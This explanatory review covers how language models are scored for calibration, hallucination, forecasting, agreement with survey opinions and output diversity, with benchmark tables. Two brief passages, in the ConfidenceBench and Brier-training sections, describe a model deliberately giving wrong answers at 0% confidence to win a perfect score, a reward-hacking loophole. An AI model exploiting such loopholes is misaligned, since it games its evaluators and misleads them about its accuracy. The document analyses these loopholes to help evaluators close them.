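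Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to adopt the rule, because developers can ignore a separate hallucination test while the main leaderboards still reward guessing. They also want the prompt to state the threshold. Otherwise, the best model depends on an unstated penalty. A model given the threshold can adjust to it, guessing in a quiz and abstaining in a medical consultation.

This rule discourages bluffing but not collapse. Each response still has a fixed expected score, so the four-line proof applies, and the penalty only changes which response has the highest expected score.

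Pressure to avoid errors might even reduce variety. Kalai and colleagues cite work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid outputs or miss part of the range of valid ones. This theoretical result doesn't show how much variety a real model would lose by making fewer mistakes.

### Penalties for wrong answers since 2025

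The *Nature* version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tests the proposal on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Four models took part: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers also tried a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges its two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who wanted a high score would leave it out. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty. (With no penalty, the researchers replaced abstention with a choice of the better answer, so that result is for a different procedure.)

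The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to everything.

A consistency check works only if a model's uncertainty shows up as variation between its answers. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday in their 2025 paper, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts, which a consistency check would catch. If training had made the model repeat one wrong date, that error would pass the check. Collapse can therefore make errors harder to detect, even on questions where nobody wants varied answers.

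The clearest case of adoption is *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of 6,000 difficult factual questions from Artificial Analysis, which cites Kalai and colleagues' argument. Its index runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer loses as much as a right answer gains, and declining to answer has no effect, so guessing raises the expected score only when confidence is above 50%. At launch, the best score was 4.8, and all but three models were wrong more often than right (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Scores have improved since. Gemini 4 Argon currently has the lowest hallucination rate, a related measure, of the models listed in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, at 4%.

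Artificial Analysis also added AA-Omniscience to its main index, but still gives accuracy more weight than avoiding hallucination. In version 5.0, they count for 10% and 5% of the total respectively, according to Sebastian Raschka's breakdown. The company argues that attempts that might fail are useful in some other work, such as coding. That is reasonable when a user can run the code to see whether it works.

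Other adopters are mostly research projects, and they differ in what they tell the model about the scoring. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests commercial systems that look up documents before answering, and it deducts 4 points for a wrong answer, which implies an 80% threshold. It doesn't tell the systems about the penalty, so that it measures how they behave as sold. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives the model a threshold and uses the same rule for training and testing. At a threshold of 85%, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85, which is Kalai and colleagues' scale multiplied by 0.15.

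*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tells models the penalty but leaves them to work out the threshold. The models scored lower than they could have by acting on their own stated confidence, which shows that a model can report a sensible probability and still fail to use it.

Older benchmarks have changed less. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (September 2026) lists four of them as dominant on leaderboards: MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K. None gives credit for abstaining.

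### Forecasting benchmarks

Forecasting is the most natural use of proper scoring rules, because a forecast is a probability and the outcome eventually becomes known. For a yes/no event, researchers usually report the squared error (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability of yes and y is 1 if the outcome is yes and 0 if it is no. Lower scores are better. This is a rescaling of the Brier score defined above, which equals 1 − 2(p − y)².

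*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) uses an event with a 60% chance of happening to show why accuracy isn't enough. Forecasts of 60% and 100% both count as "yes", so both are right 60% of the time, but their expected squared errors are 0.24 and 0.40.

The benchmark Prophet Arena takes questions from Kalshi, an exchange where people trade contracts on future events. Every model gets the same news summaries and market prices, then gives a probability for each possible result. The main test covered 1,367 events, about three quarters of them about sports, and excluded forecasts made within three hours of the result.

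| Forecaster | Squared error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 |
| Market prices | 0.187 | 0.069 |

A forecaster who always said 50% would score 0.25. GPT-5's small lead over the market is well within the margin of error. The models could also see the market prices, and copying them would have produced almost the same score. The calibration figures are better evidence of skill. The two measures can disagree, as with Llama 4 Scout in the table, which was better calibrated than the market but had a much larger squared error.

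Newer benchmarks don't always use a proper score as their main measure. *WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 345 past questions while hiding any evidence dated after the forecast. It calculates Brier and log scores but uses accuracy as its main measure of outcomes. Access to search raised average accuracy from 58.7% to 68.8%. Chi and colleagues conclude that models can find relevant evidence but still struggle to turn it into calibrated probabilities.

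Forecasting scores reward a model for giving the same answer each time when the evidence is the same. If an event has a 60% chance, a model that says 40% half the time and 80% the other half is right on average, but its expected squared error is 0.28, compared with 0.24 for saying 60% every time. A model should express the range of possible outcomes through the probabilities in each forecast, since changing the forecast at random only adds noise. Good forecasting scores are therefore little evidence of whether the same model would give varied metaphors.

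### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, apply the squared error to a model's confidence in its own answers. The benchmark, published in July, has 200 private multiple-choice questions in four equal groups: spatial reasoning, precise calculation, recalling a particular word from a well-known book, and facts that a model has no way of knowing, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each of 15 models answered every question three times and gave a probability that its answer was correct.

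Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest error, 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest, 0.367. Guessing at random among the four options and stating 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

These scores are easy to misread because they depend on both accuracy and how well confidence tracks correctness. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the answers right, so it could have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. The volunteer got 70.5% right, so a constant 70.5% would have scored 0.208. Compared with these baselines, setting confidence separately for each answer lowered the volunteer's error by about half and the model's by a little over a quarter. On this comparison the volunteer was better at telling right answers from wrong ones,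 though one person is a very small sample.

The score also has a loophole, because a model that deliberately picked wrong answers and gave each 0% confidence would get the best possible error, 0. There is no sign that any model did this, and evaluators can guard against it by also reporting accuracy, but the loophole matters in training.

### Training with a Brier term

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by adding the score to an ordinary reward for correctness. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and the reward is

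c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward works out to p² − (q − p)². The best confidence is therefore q = p, which leaves p², and the best answer is the one most likely to be right.

In the 60/40 example, "A, 60% sure" has an expected reward of 0.36 and "B, 40% sure" has 0.16. Mixing the two in proportion to their probabilities earns 0.28. The reward includes a scoring rule that is proper for the stated confidence, but its expected value is linear in the output distribution, so it favours collapse to A just as pass@1 does.

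If the log score replaces the Brier score, the model can expect a higher reward for being wrong on purpose whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. For example, "A, 60% sure" has an expected reward of 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. Giving correctness more weight would lower the 65% threshold but never to zero, because the log score has no lower bound. Damani and colleagues prove that the method works for any bounded proper rule if correctness has enough weight.

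They tested it on Qwen2.5-7B using HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the needed paragraphs so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

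The Brier term almost eliminated the calibration error on the task the model had trained on and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On unfamiliar tests, it halved the error compared with ordinary training, but the error was still large at 0.21. The model's confidences in rival answers to the same question often added up to more than 100% on those tests, which coherent probabilities cannot do.

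Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from extra reasoning. When the researchers asked the ordinary trained model to analyse its uncertainty, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. On mathematics, the Brier term reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10, but a separate model trained to predict whether the answers were right did equally well.

Calibrated confidence can also help when a model answers the same question several times. Weighting each answer's vote by the model's confidence in it gave higher accuracy than a plain majority vote. The weighting helps only if the answers sometimes disagree, so a fully collapsed model would gain nothing.

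### Five proper rules, five different forecasters

All proper scoring rules give forecasters their best expected score for reporting their true beliefs, but the rules differ in how heavily they penalise each error. Suppose one event has a 10% chance and a forecaster says 1%, while another has a 59% chance and the forecaster says 50%. Both forecasts are nine percentage points too low, and the Brier score penalises the two errors equally on average. The log score penalises the first error about nine times as heavily.

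In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (August 2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues tested whether such differences matter in training. They trained copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 yes/no questions about news events, changing only the reward. Besides the log and Brier scores, they used the spherical score, which is p / √(p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the probability given to the actual outcome, and two "beta" scores. Beta(2,8) puts more weight on errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on errors near 50%. The table gives results on 965 other questions.

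| Reward | Squared error | Calibration error | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.186 | 0.110 | 663 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 2,692 |

All five rewards improved the model's forecasts. The answer was "yes" for 28.5% of the test questions, so always forecasting 28.5% would give a Brier score of 0.204. Training with the log or Brier score roughly doubled the model's advantage over that simple forecast. The first four rules differed little, and the main comparison used one training run per rule, so their exact order could be due to chance. When the log and Brier runs were repeated, small differences in overall performance did vary from run to run. More consistently, the log-trained model's forecasts had less random noise, while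 the Brier-trained model extracted more information from the evidence.

The log score caused no perverse incentive in Turtel and colleagues' setting because the model couldn't choose which event to forecast, whereas Damani and colleagues' model chose the answer whose correctness it then had to predict. Turtel and colleagues also limited forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so that one very bad forecast couldn't outweigh the rest. They left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation because rescaling each group of rewards can undo the incentive that makes a scoring rule proper.

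### Hidden probabilities and missing references

An evaluator needs the output distribution to apply these rules to the answers themselves. Many commercial providers don't reveal token probabilities, which is one reason ConfidenceBench asks models to state their confidence. Even a full set of token probabilities can mislead, because the same answer can be worded in many ways, each with its own probability. Models that reason before answering have also usually reached an answer before they write it down, so the final tokens look almost certain. When Damani and colleagues used the probabilities of those tokens to measure confidence for their ordinary trained model, the calibration error was 0.36, almost as bad as for the model's stated confidence.

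Two-sample scoring avoids both problems because it needs only finished answers and a way to decide whether they match. Each comparison scores −1, 0 or 1, so one prompt gives little information, but with 1,000 prompts the standard error is at most about 0.03. Evaluators who already run every task several times could calculate the score from their existing answers wherever a reference exists.

The reference is the harder requirement to meet. A forecast has an outcome and a factual question has an answer key, but a prompt like "Write a metaphor about time" has neither, so the evaluator has to choose a target distribution, such as the metaphors people write, and collect answers from it. One human answer per prompt is enough if there are many prompts, because each prompt's score is correct in expectation. Surveys can supply the target for opinion questions.

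Human answers also contain mistakes, and a proper scoring rule rewards a model for reproducing them at the human rate. If 20% of people name the wrong capital of Australia, the best-scoring model does so 20% of the time. Pretraining has a similar effect because it maximises the log score on human text. Kalai and colleagues show that such training creates errors even when the text has none. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. An evaluator who wants variety without errors therefore has to filter the reference answers for quality, or use proper scoring rules only on prompts where the goal is to match the spread of human answers.

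## Comparing a model's answers with survey data on people

If a survey finds that 60% of a population supports a policy and 40% opposes it, an evaluator can check whether a model's answers split the same way. A collapsed model does badly on this test whenever people disagree. But the result depends heavily on how the evaluator obtains the model's distribution, because a model can describe a population's opinions fairly accurately and still give the same answer nearly every time.

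### Matching a population

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call a model distributionally pluralistic with respect to a chosen population if it is as likely as that population to give each answer. They distinguish this from two other aims. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers, for example by summarising them in one reply. A steerably pluralistic model faithfully adopts a particular perspective on request. A model that gives everyone the same fair summary of a debate is Overton-pluralistic but not distributionally pluralistic, because its answers don't vary.

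Most tests of distributional pluralism reuse existing opinion polls. OpinionQA, which Santurkar and colleagues released in 2023, has 1,498 questions on 15 topics from the Pew Research Center's American surveys, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). GlobalOpinionQA adds questions from international surveys. Open-ended questions rarely come with response frequencies, but *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) takes them from the television quiz *Family Feud*, where contestants guess what 100 people said. For one question, 49 people answered magazines, 43 newspapers and 4 road signs.

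*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviewed 70 works available by mid-October 2026. Of these, 29 specified both a kind of pluralism and a real population to compare with. Some covered several kinds or populations, which made 38 combinations: 18 distributional, 16 steerable and 4 Overton. Comparing response frequencies is therefore common among researchers who study pluralism. The review doesn't cover the evaluations developers publish with new models, so it isn't evidence that developers use these measures.

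### Measuring the distance

Let P be the model's distribution over the answer options and Q the population's. A common measure of the gap is the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/M(x)) + ½ Σ Q(x) log₂(Q(x)/M(x))

Here M is the average of P and Q, and an option with zero probability adds nothing to its sum. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

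Suppose 60% of people answer yes and 40% no, and a model always answers yes. M is then 80% yes and 20% no. The first sum is log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32, and the second is 0.6 · log₂(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 · log₂(0.4/0.2) = 0.15. The JS divergence is half their total, or 0.24. The table compares this model with two others. Majority-label accuracy is the share of a model's answers that match the population's most common answer.

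| Model's answers | Majority-label accuracy | Total variation distance | JS divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 100% | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 60% yes, 40% no | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 45% yes, 55% no | 45% | 0.15 | 0.02 |

The collapsed model, which always says yes, ranks last on both distances, but it would rank first if an evaluator treated the majority opinion as the correct answer. The third model favors the minority answer, yet its distribution of answers is much closer to the population's than the collapsed model's is.

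Some papers report the square root of the JS divergence, called the JS distance, which would be 0.49 for the collapsed model. Neither version accounts for the order of the options. The Wasserstein distance does. On a four-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", it multiplies the share of answers that has to move by the number of steps. Moving 20% of the answers to the neighbouring option gives a distance of 0.2, and moving them from one end of the scale to the other gives 0.6. The total variation distance is 0.2 in both cases.

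The distance can also be small when a model leaves out an opinion entirely. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, people's answers split 70/20/10 and a model's answers split 70/30/0. The total variation distance is only 0.1, although the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chose.

### Three ways to obtain a model's distribution

An evaluator can read the probabilities that a model assigns to the answer letters, sample many answers and count them, or ask the model to state percentages. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) compared the first method, the third, and a variant of the second in which the model writes 30 answers in a single reply. They asked models to represent groups such as Democrats, or the people of a particular country, on political questions, cultural questions and interest in books. The table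 gives the average total variation distance from the real groups' answers.

| Model | Stated percentages | 30 answers in one reply | Answer probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Giving every option equal probability would have scored 0.363. GPT-4's answer probabilities were much worse than this, while its stated percentages were much better. On the American political questions and the books, GPT-4's stated percentages scored 0.204, only a little better than the 0.250 scored by crowdworkers who estimated other people's opinions.

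The gap remains in newer models. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave two Claude and two Llama models the demographic profiles of real survey respondents. On American social attitudes, the JS divergence between the models' combined answers and people's was 0.056 to 0.090 when the models gave single answers, but 0.011 to 0.023 when they gave percentages. On questions from the World Values Survey, which covers many countries, the ranges were 0.23 to 0.38 and 0.037 to 0.046. (The second range leaves out the smallest model, whose percentages were mostly unusable.)

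One likely reason is that the best guess about an individual is the most common answer among similar people. If 55% of one group and 45% of another support a policy, a model that always gives the likelier answer will show 100% support in one group and none in the other. Collapse within each group can therefore exaggerate the differences between groups. Chen and colleagues found that political views explained about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% in the models' answers. Models also exaggerated group differences when they gave percentages, so guessing the most common answer can't be the only cause.

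The same reasoning applies to benchmarks that score guesses about individuals. *SocioBench* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that models guessed 30% to 40% of individual survey answers correctly. A model can maximise that score by giving the most likely answer for each profile, so the score rewards collapse, just as pass@1 does. The score also can't reach 100%, because people with the same profile give different answers.

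The methods can even disagree about which answer is most likely. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, asked three models to answer World Values Survey questions as a typical person from a given country would. On 37% of the questions, the option with the highest stated percentage differed from the one with the highest answer probability. A model could therefore get a good distance score for its percentages but usually give a different answer from the one they favour.

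The researchers suggest scoring a weighted average of the two distributions. Across six models and three datasets, this raised agreement with the model's most probable answer from 71.6% to 95.6%, while the total variation distance from people's answers grew from 0.288 to 0.338. The average describes the model more fairly, but it doesn't change the answers users get.

Sampling a model's answers sometimes matches human opinion better than asking it to state percentages. Pavlovic and Poesio (2024), in *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*, tested GPT-3.5 on datasets where several people had judged whether a text was offensive or abusive. On texts about Brexit, ten sampled answers gave a JS divergence of 0.04 to 0.05, depending on the temperature, compared with 0.14 for stated percentages. But the human judges were unanimous on 69% of the texts in that dataset.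 A model can match a unanimous panel exactly by repeating one answer, but when asked for percentages it tends to split them between answers. The best method therefore depends partly on how divided people are.

### Base models and assistants

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier studies reached conflicting results because they mixed two tasks. In emulation, the model answers as one person at a time, and the researchers combine the answers. In estimation, the model predicts the population's percentages directly.

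They compared three base models with their assistant versions on 59 four-option questions about the economy from a Pew survey. The models represented either the whole public or one of six groups, such as Republicans or people with high incomes. For emulation, the models gave interview answers in their own words, and an AI judge assigned each answer to an option. The table gives average total variation distances.

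| Model | Emulation: base | Emulation: assistant | Estimation: base | Estimation: assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The base models were far better at emulation, and two of the three assistants were better at estimation. The assistants scored poorly on emulation even though the researchers raised the assistants' sampling temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety. The assistants' answers were 8 to 14 times as similar to each other as the base models' answers were, by a measure based on pairs of adjacent words.

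The base models' success was modest, however. Equal probabilities for all four options would have scored 0.271, about the same as their emulation. They clearly beat that baseline on Wasserstein distance, with distances of 0.415 to 0.457 against 0.582, so their errors tended to fall on neighbouring options. They also reproduced the pattern of differences between groups better than the assistants did. The base models shrank those differences to about 70% of their real size, while the assistants roughly doubled them.

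These results suggest using a base model to generate varied responses and an assistant model to predict percentages. The evidence covers one topic and models of up to 32 billion parameters. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best estimation score, 0.142, but Grief-Albert and colleagues couldn't test its base version because Anthropic hasn't released it.

### Building a population from groups

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, try to predict a country's opinions without using any survey answers. For each question, a language model chooses which attributes matter, such as religion or education, in addition to age and gender. The software uses public statistics about the country to combine these attributes into groups, and drops implausible combinations. A model then writes several viewpoints for each group and predicts a distribution of answers for each one. The final estimate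 averages the predictions within each group and then across groups.

The researchers tested four models on 28,763 country-question pairs from GlobalOpinionQA, and separately on its health and environment questions. The method's JS distance was 8.4% to 26.4% lower than with Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that averages predictions from models trained on different communities' texts. With Qwen2.5 7B, the distance was 0.391 when the researchers simply named the country, 0.355 with Modular Pluralism and 0.268 with the new method.

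Some of that gain may come from averaging alone. The researchers read the answer probabilities at a temperature of 0.1, which pushes each prediction towards a single option, and averaging many such predictions restores some spread. Giving every group equal weight worked slightly better than weighting groups by population, with a distance of 0.268 rather than 0.275 for Qwen2.5. The true population shares would be the right weights if the predictions for each group were accurate, but the researchers found larger errors for larger groups. They also had to estimate group sizes by treating attributes such as age and religion as independent.

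Training on real survey results can work better than the demographic method, but its results vary more between models. On questions that none of the methods had trained on, a fine-tuning method by Cao and colleagues (2025) had a JS distance of 0.217 with one model and 0.539 with another. The demographic method, which needs no such training, had distances between 0.270 and 0.292 across all four models.

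### Models that are too varied

A model's answers can differ from people's by being too evenly spread as well as too concentrated. In Liu and colleagues' tests on the World Values Survey, people's answers had an average entropy of 0.77. The models' answer probabilities were too concentrated, with an entropy of 0.17 to 0.51, but the percentages they stated were too evenly spread, at 0.83 to 0.87. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) similarly found that models answering security surveys reproduced the overall shape of people's responses but gave rare options too much probability.

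Overly even percentages can produce misleading scores. Without instructions to represent any country, OLMo 3.1 32B stated percentages that matched Mongolians' survey answers better than those of all but one of 66 countries and regions, although its training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers were close to evenly spread, so a model with no information about Mongolia could score well by spreading its percentages evenly. Evaluators should therefore always report the score for equal probabilities as a baseline.

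Skobelev and colleagues, whose fine-tuning brought the variety of models' survey answers close to people's, also studied computer programs. They measured the average structural similarity among each model's programs and divided it by the average among correct programs that people wrote for the same problems. Before training, the ratio ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 across four models. The two Qwen models had ratios below 1, so their programs varied more than people's, while the two Gemma models' programs varied less. Training on human solutions moved all four ratios towards 1. Some of the Qwen models' extra variety may have come from mistakes, because the human programs had passed the tests but the models' programs only had to be valid Python.

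They also explain why a partly trained model can err in either direction. Let p(x) be the true probability of an answer and b(x) the model's average error on it over repeated training runs. The expected ratio of the model's chance of repeating an answer to people's chance is

1 + [variance + Σ b(x)² + 2 Σ p(x)b(x)] / Σ p(x)²

The variance measures how much the model's probabilities change from one training run to another. The first two terms in the brackets can't be negative, so they can only raise the ratio, towards too little variety. The third is negative when the model gives common answers too little probability. For example, suppose people split 80/10/10 among three answers and an untrained model always gives each answer a probability of one third. The variance is 0, the second term is 0.33 and the third is −0.65, so the ratio is about 0.5, which means that two of the model's answers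 match about half as often as two people's answers do.

A small amount of training can also make the variety in a model's answers less like that in people's. One model started with about the right amount of variety, but training on a small set of answers from an American survey raised its ratio to 2.22. With more than about 3,000 training examples, the median ratio for every model and survey was within 10% of 1. A ratio of 1 shows only that the amount of variety is right, and a model whose answers split 40/60 when people's split 60/40 also has a ratio of 1. Evaluators therefore also need a measure of the distance between the model's distribution of answers and people's.

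### Keeping every annotator's label

Researchers can make a similar comparison when they test software that classifies text. Several people usually label each item, and the dataset's creators often keep only the most common label. A soft label records how the labels divided. In one sarcasm dataset, four people rated the reply "hi" to a greeting of "hi!" on a scale from 1 (not at all sarcastic) to 6. Two chose 1, one chose 2 and one chose 3, so the soft label is 50/25/25. The most common label alone would suggest that the reply was not at all sarcastic.

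The Learning with Disagreements shared tasks, held in 2021, 2023 and 2025, are competitions to predict soft labels. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes how the scoring changed. The first two editions used cross-entropy, which is the average log score with its sign reversed. A drawback is that a perfect prediction scores 0 when annotators agree but 0.67 when they split 60/40. The 2023 edition also scored the majority label. In 2025 the organisers replaced both measures with the Wasserstein distance for ordered ratings and the Manhattan distance, which is twice the total variation distance, for other labels.

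Fifteen teams competed in 2025. On irony detection, the best system had a Manhattan distance of 0.42, compared with 0.52 for a baseline that gave every item the most frequent soft label in the training data. The gains were larger on rating paraphrases on an 11-point scale, where the best Wasserstein distance was 0.98 and the baseline's was 3.23. The three top-ranked teams predicted each annotator's label and then combined the predictions. The test used the same annotators as the training data, so it didn't show whether this approach works for new annotators.

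Most items had only about four or five annotators, so the Manhattan distance can reward overconfidence. Suppose 90% of all readers would find a reply ironic. A panel of five would be unanimous 59% of the time, and predicting 100% would give an expected distance of 0.20, lower than the 0.24 from predicting the true 90%. With 25 annotators, the number that Jiang and colleagues used for chatbot answers, the best prediction would be 92%. Squared error doesn't have this problem, because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. How to evaluate such tasks remains unsettled. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), the report on the second competition, called for more thought about it, and so did the organisers in 2025.

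### Whose opinions, and for what purpose?

A distance measure can't determine which population a model should match. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty for a general assistant such as ChatGPT, whose users live all over the world. But evaluations based on votes also depend on a population, which is whoever happens to vote. With a survey comparison, the evaluator at least chooses the population explicitly and can report separate scores for several populations.

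Scoring each group separately matters because errors for different groups can cancel out in the overall result. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equally large groups, one with 80% support for an option and the other with 20%. A model that swaps the two figures matches the overall 50/50 split exactly, although its total variation distance is 0.6 for each group.

Matching a population can mean reproducing its prejudices as well as its factual errors. If 20% of people hold a hateful opinion, a perfect match requires the model to express it in 20% of its answers. Sorensen and colleagues suggest first restricting the model to reasonable answers. If the other opinions have 50% and 30% support, removing the hateful one and rescaling the rest to total 100% gives 62.5% and 37.5%. Someone has to decide which opinions are reasonable, and the target no longer matches the survey. The original figures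 would suit a researcher studying prejudice but not a company offering an assistant to the public.

Even with harmless opinions, random variation makes little sense for someone who asks a single question. A voter who asks whether a tax is fair would be better served by a summary of both sides than by a 60% chance of hearing one and a 40% chance of hearing the other. Distributional pluralism is more useful when someone collects many answers, as in a simulated survey. An evaluator can test a summary by counting the distinct viewpoints it includes, and use distance scores only for large sets of answers.

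However, matching people's answers to each question separately isn't enough for every simulation. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and scored how well they preserved the relationships between answers to different questions. The best model scored 0.81, about the same as a simple statistical method (0.82). Real answers from the same people scored 0.89, so even a perfect simulation should not be expected to reach 1. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) used an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. It found that simulated answers that looked more like people's were only slightly better at predicting how an intervention would change people's answers.

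Surveys are also samples, so even a model that matched the whole population exactly would not get a distance of 0. If opinion divides 60/40, the expected total variation distance between the population and a random sample of 1,000 people is about 0.01. For a subgroup of 50 people, it is about 0.06, which is larger than the difference between GPT-4's stated percentages and its 30-answer sequences. Taking only a limited number of answers from the model adds error too. Meister and colleagues calculated that 30 random draws from the correct distribution would have an average distance of 0.115 on their questions.

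Evaluators can reduce this noise by collecting more model answers and leaving out very small groups, and they can report the uncertainty that remains. Larger samples don't reduce other errors, such as those caused by changes in opinion after a survey was taken. Grief-Albert and colleagues, for example, compared models trained on text from as late as 2025 with a survey from 2019.

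## Diversity and coverage benchmarks

Evaluators can sample several answers from a model and measure how much they differ, even without a human distribution for comparison. The result depends on what counts as a difference and whether bad answers are included. When only good answers count, models trained on human preferences can be more varied than their base models, which challenges the usual view that this training collapses diversity.

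### Wording and meaning

The simplest measures compare words. Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a set of answers, divided by the total number of n-word sequences. Self-BLEU adapts BLEU, a machine-translation score that counts word sequences shared with a reference text, by using the model's other answers as the references. A high Self-BLEU therefore means that the answers are alike. Both measures are cheap, and neither needs the model's probabilities, as HUSE does. But both can treat a paraphrase as a new idea, as distinct-n does here:

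| Two answers | distinct-1 | distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| "Time is a river" and "The hours flow like water" | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first pair contains two ideas and the second only one, yet the second pair scores higher.

Embedding measures score diversity as the average distance between the answers' vectors, usually 1 minus their cosine similarity. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) warns that noisy or irrelevant text can score well, so the answers should first meet a basic standard of quality.

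Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, tested whether such measures detect differences in meaning. They asked crowdworkers to write five responses with content as different as possible, then to pick one of the five and rephrase it five times. A good measure should score the first set higher. The table shows how often each measure correctly identified the kind of set, using the best possible cut-off; guessing would be right half the time.

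| Measure | Story endings | Reddit replies | Completions of three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| distinct-n | 77% | 67% | 68% |
| Sentence-BERT (embeddings) | 90% | 79% | 81% |
| Human ratings | 95% | 81% | 89% |

People did best on all three tasks, though they led the embeddings by only two points on Reddit replies. However, in pilot tests, people gave low diversity ratings to varied but badly written sets and struggled to judge more than ten answers at once.

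In newer models, lexical and embedding-based measures of diversity can move in opposite directions. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* On story prompts, the reasoning version used more varied words than the base model (0.80 against 0.23 on a refined form of distinct-n), but its stories were more similar to each other (an average embedding distance of 0.20 against 0.54).

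### How NoveltyBench works

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee et al., 2025) counts distinct answers instead of averaging the distances between answers. Its score keeps rising as a model adds distinct answers, unlike pass@k, which requires only one correct answer.

The benchmark has 1,100 prompts. The researchers wrote 100 of them, in four categories: random choices, such as rolling a 20-sided die; questions with many correct answers, such as naming an African capital; creative writing; and matters of opinion. The other 1,000 come from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o selected requests that allow several good answers, and its choices matched human labels on 85% of a sample of 100.

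The model answers each prompt ten times at temperature 1, and the software sorts the answers into groups. Two answers belong in the same group if someone who has seen one would gain little from seeing the other. Stories with the same plot but different character names therefore count as one answer, while a batch of stories with many different plots would count as varied even if they all used the same names.

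To automate this rule, the researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers and trained a small classifier on 1,000 of them. The software compares each new answer with a random member of each existing group. It adds the answer to the first group that matches, or starts a new group if none does. The number of groups is the model's distinct score, from 1 to 10.

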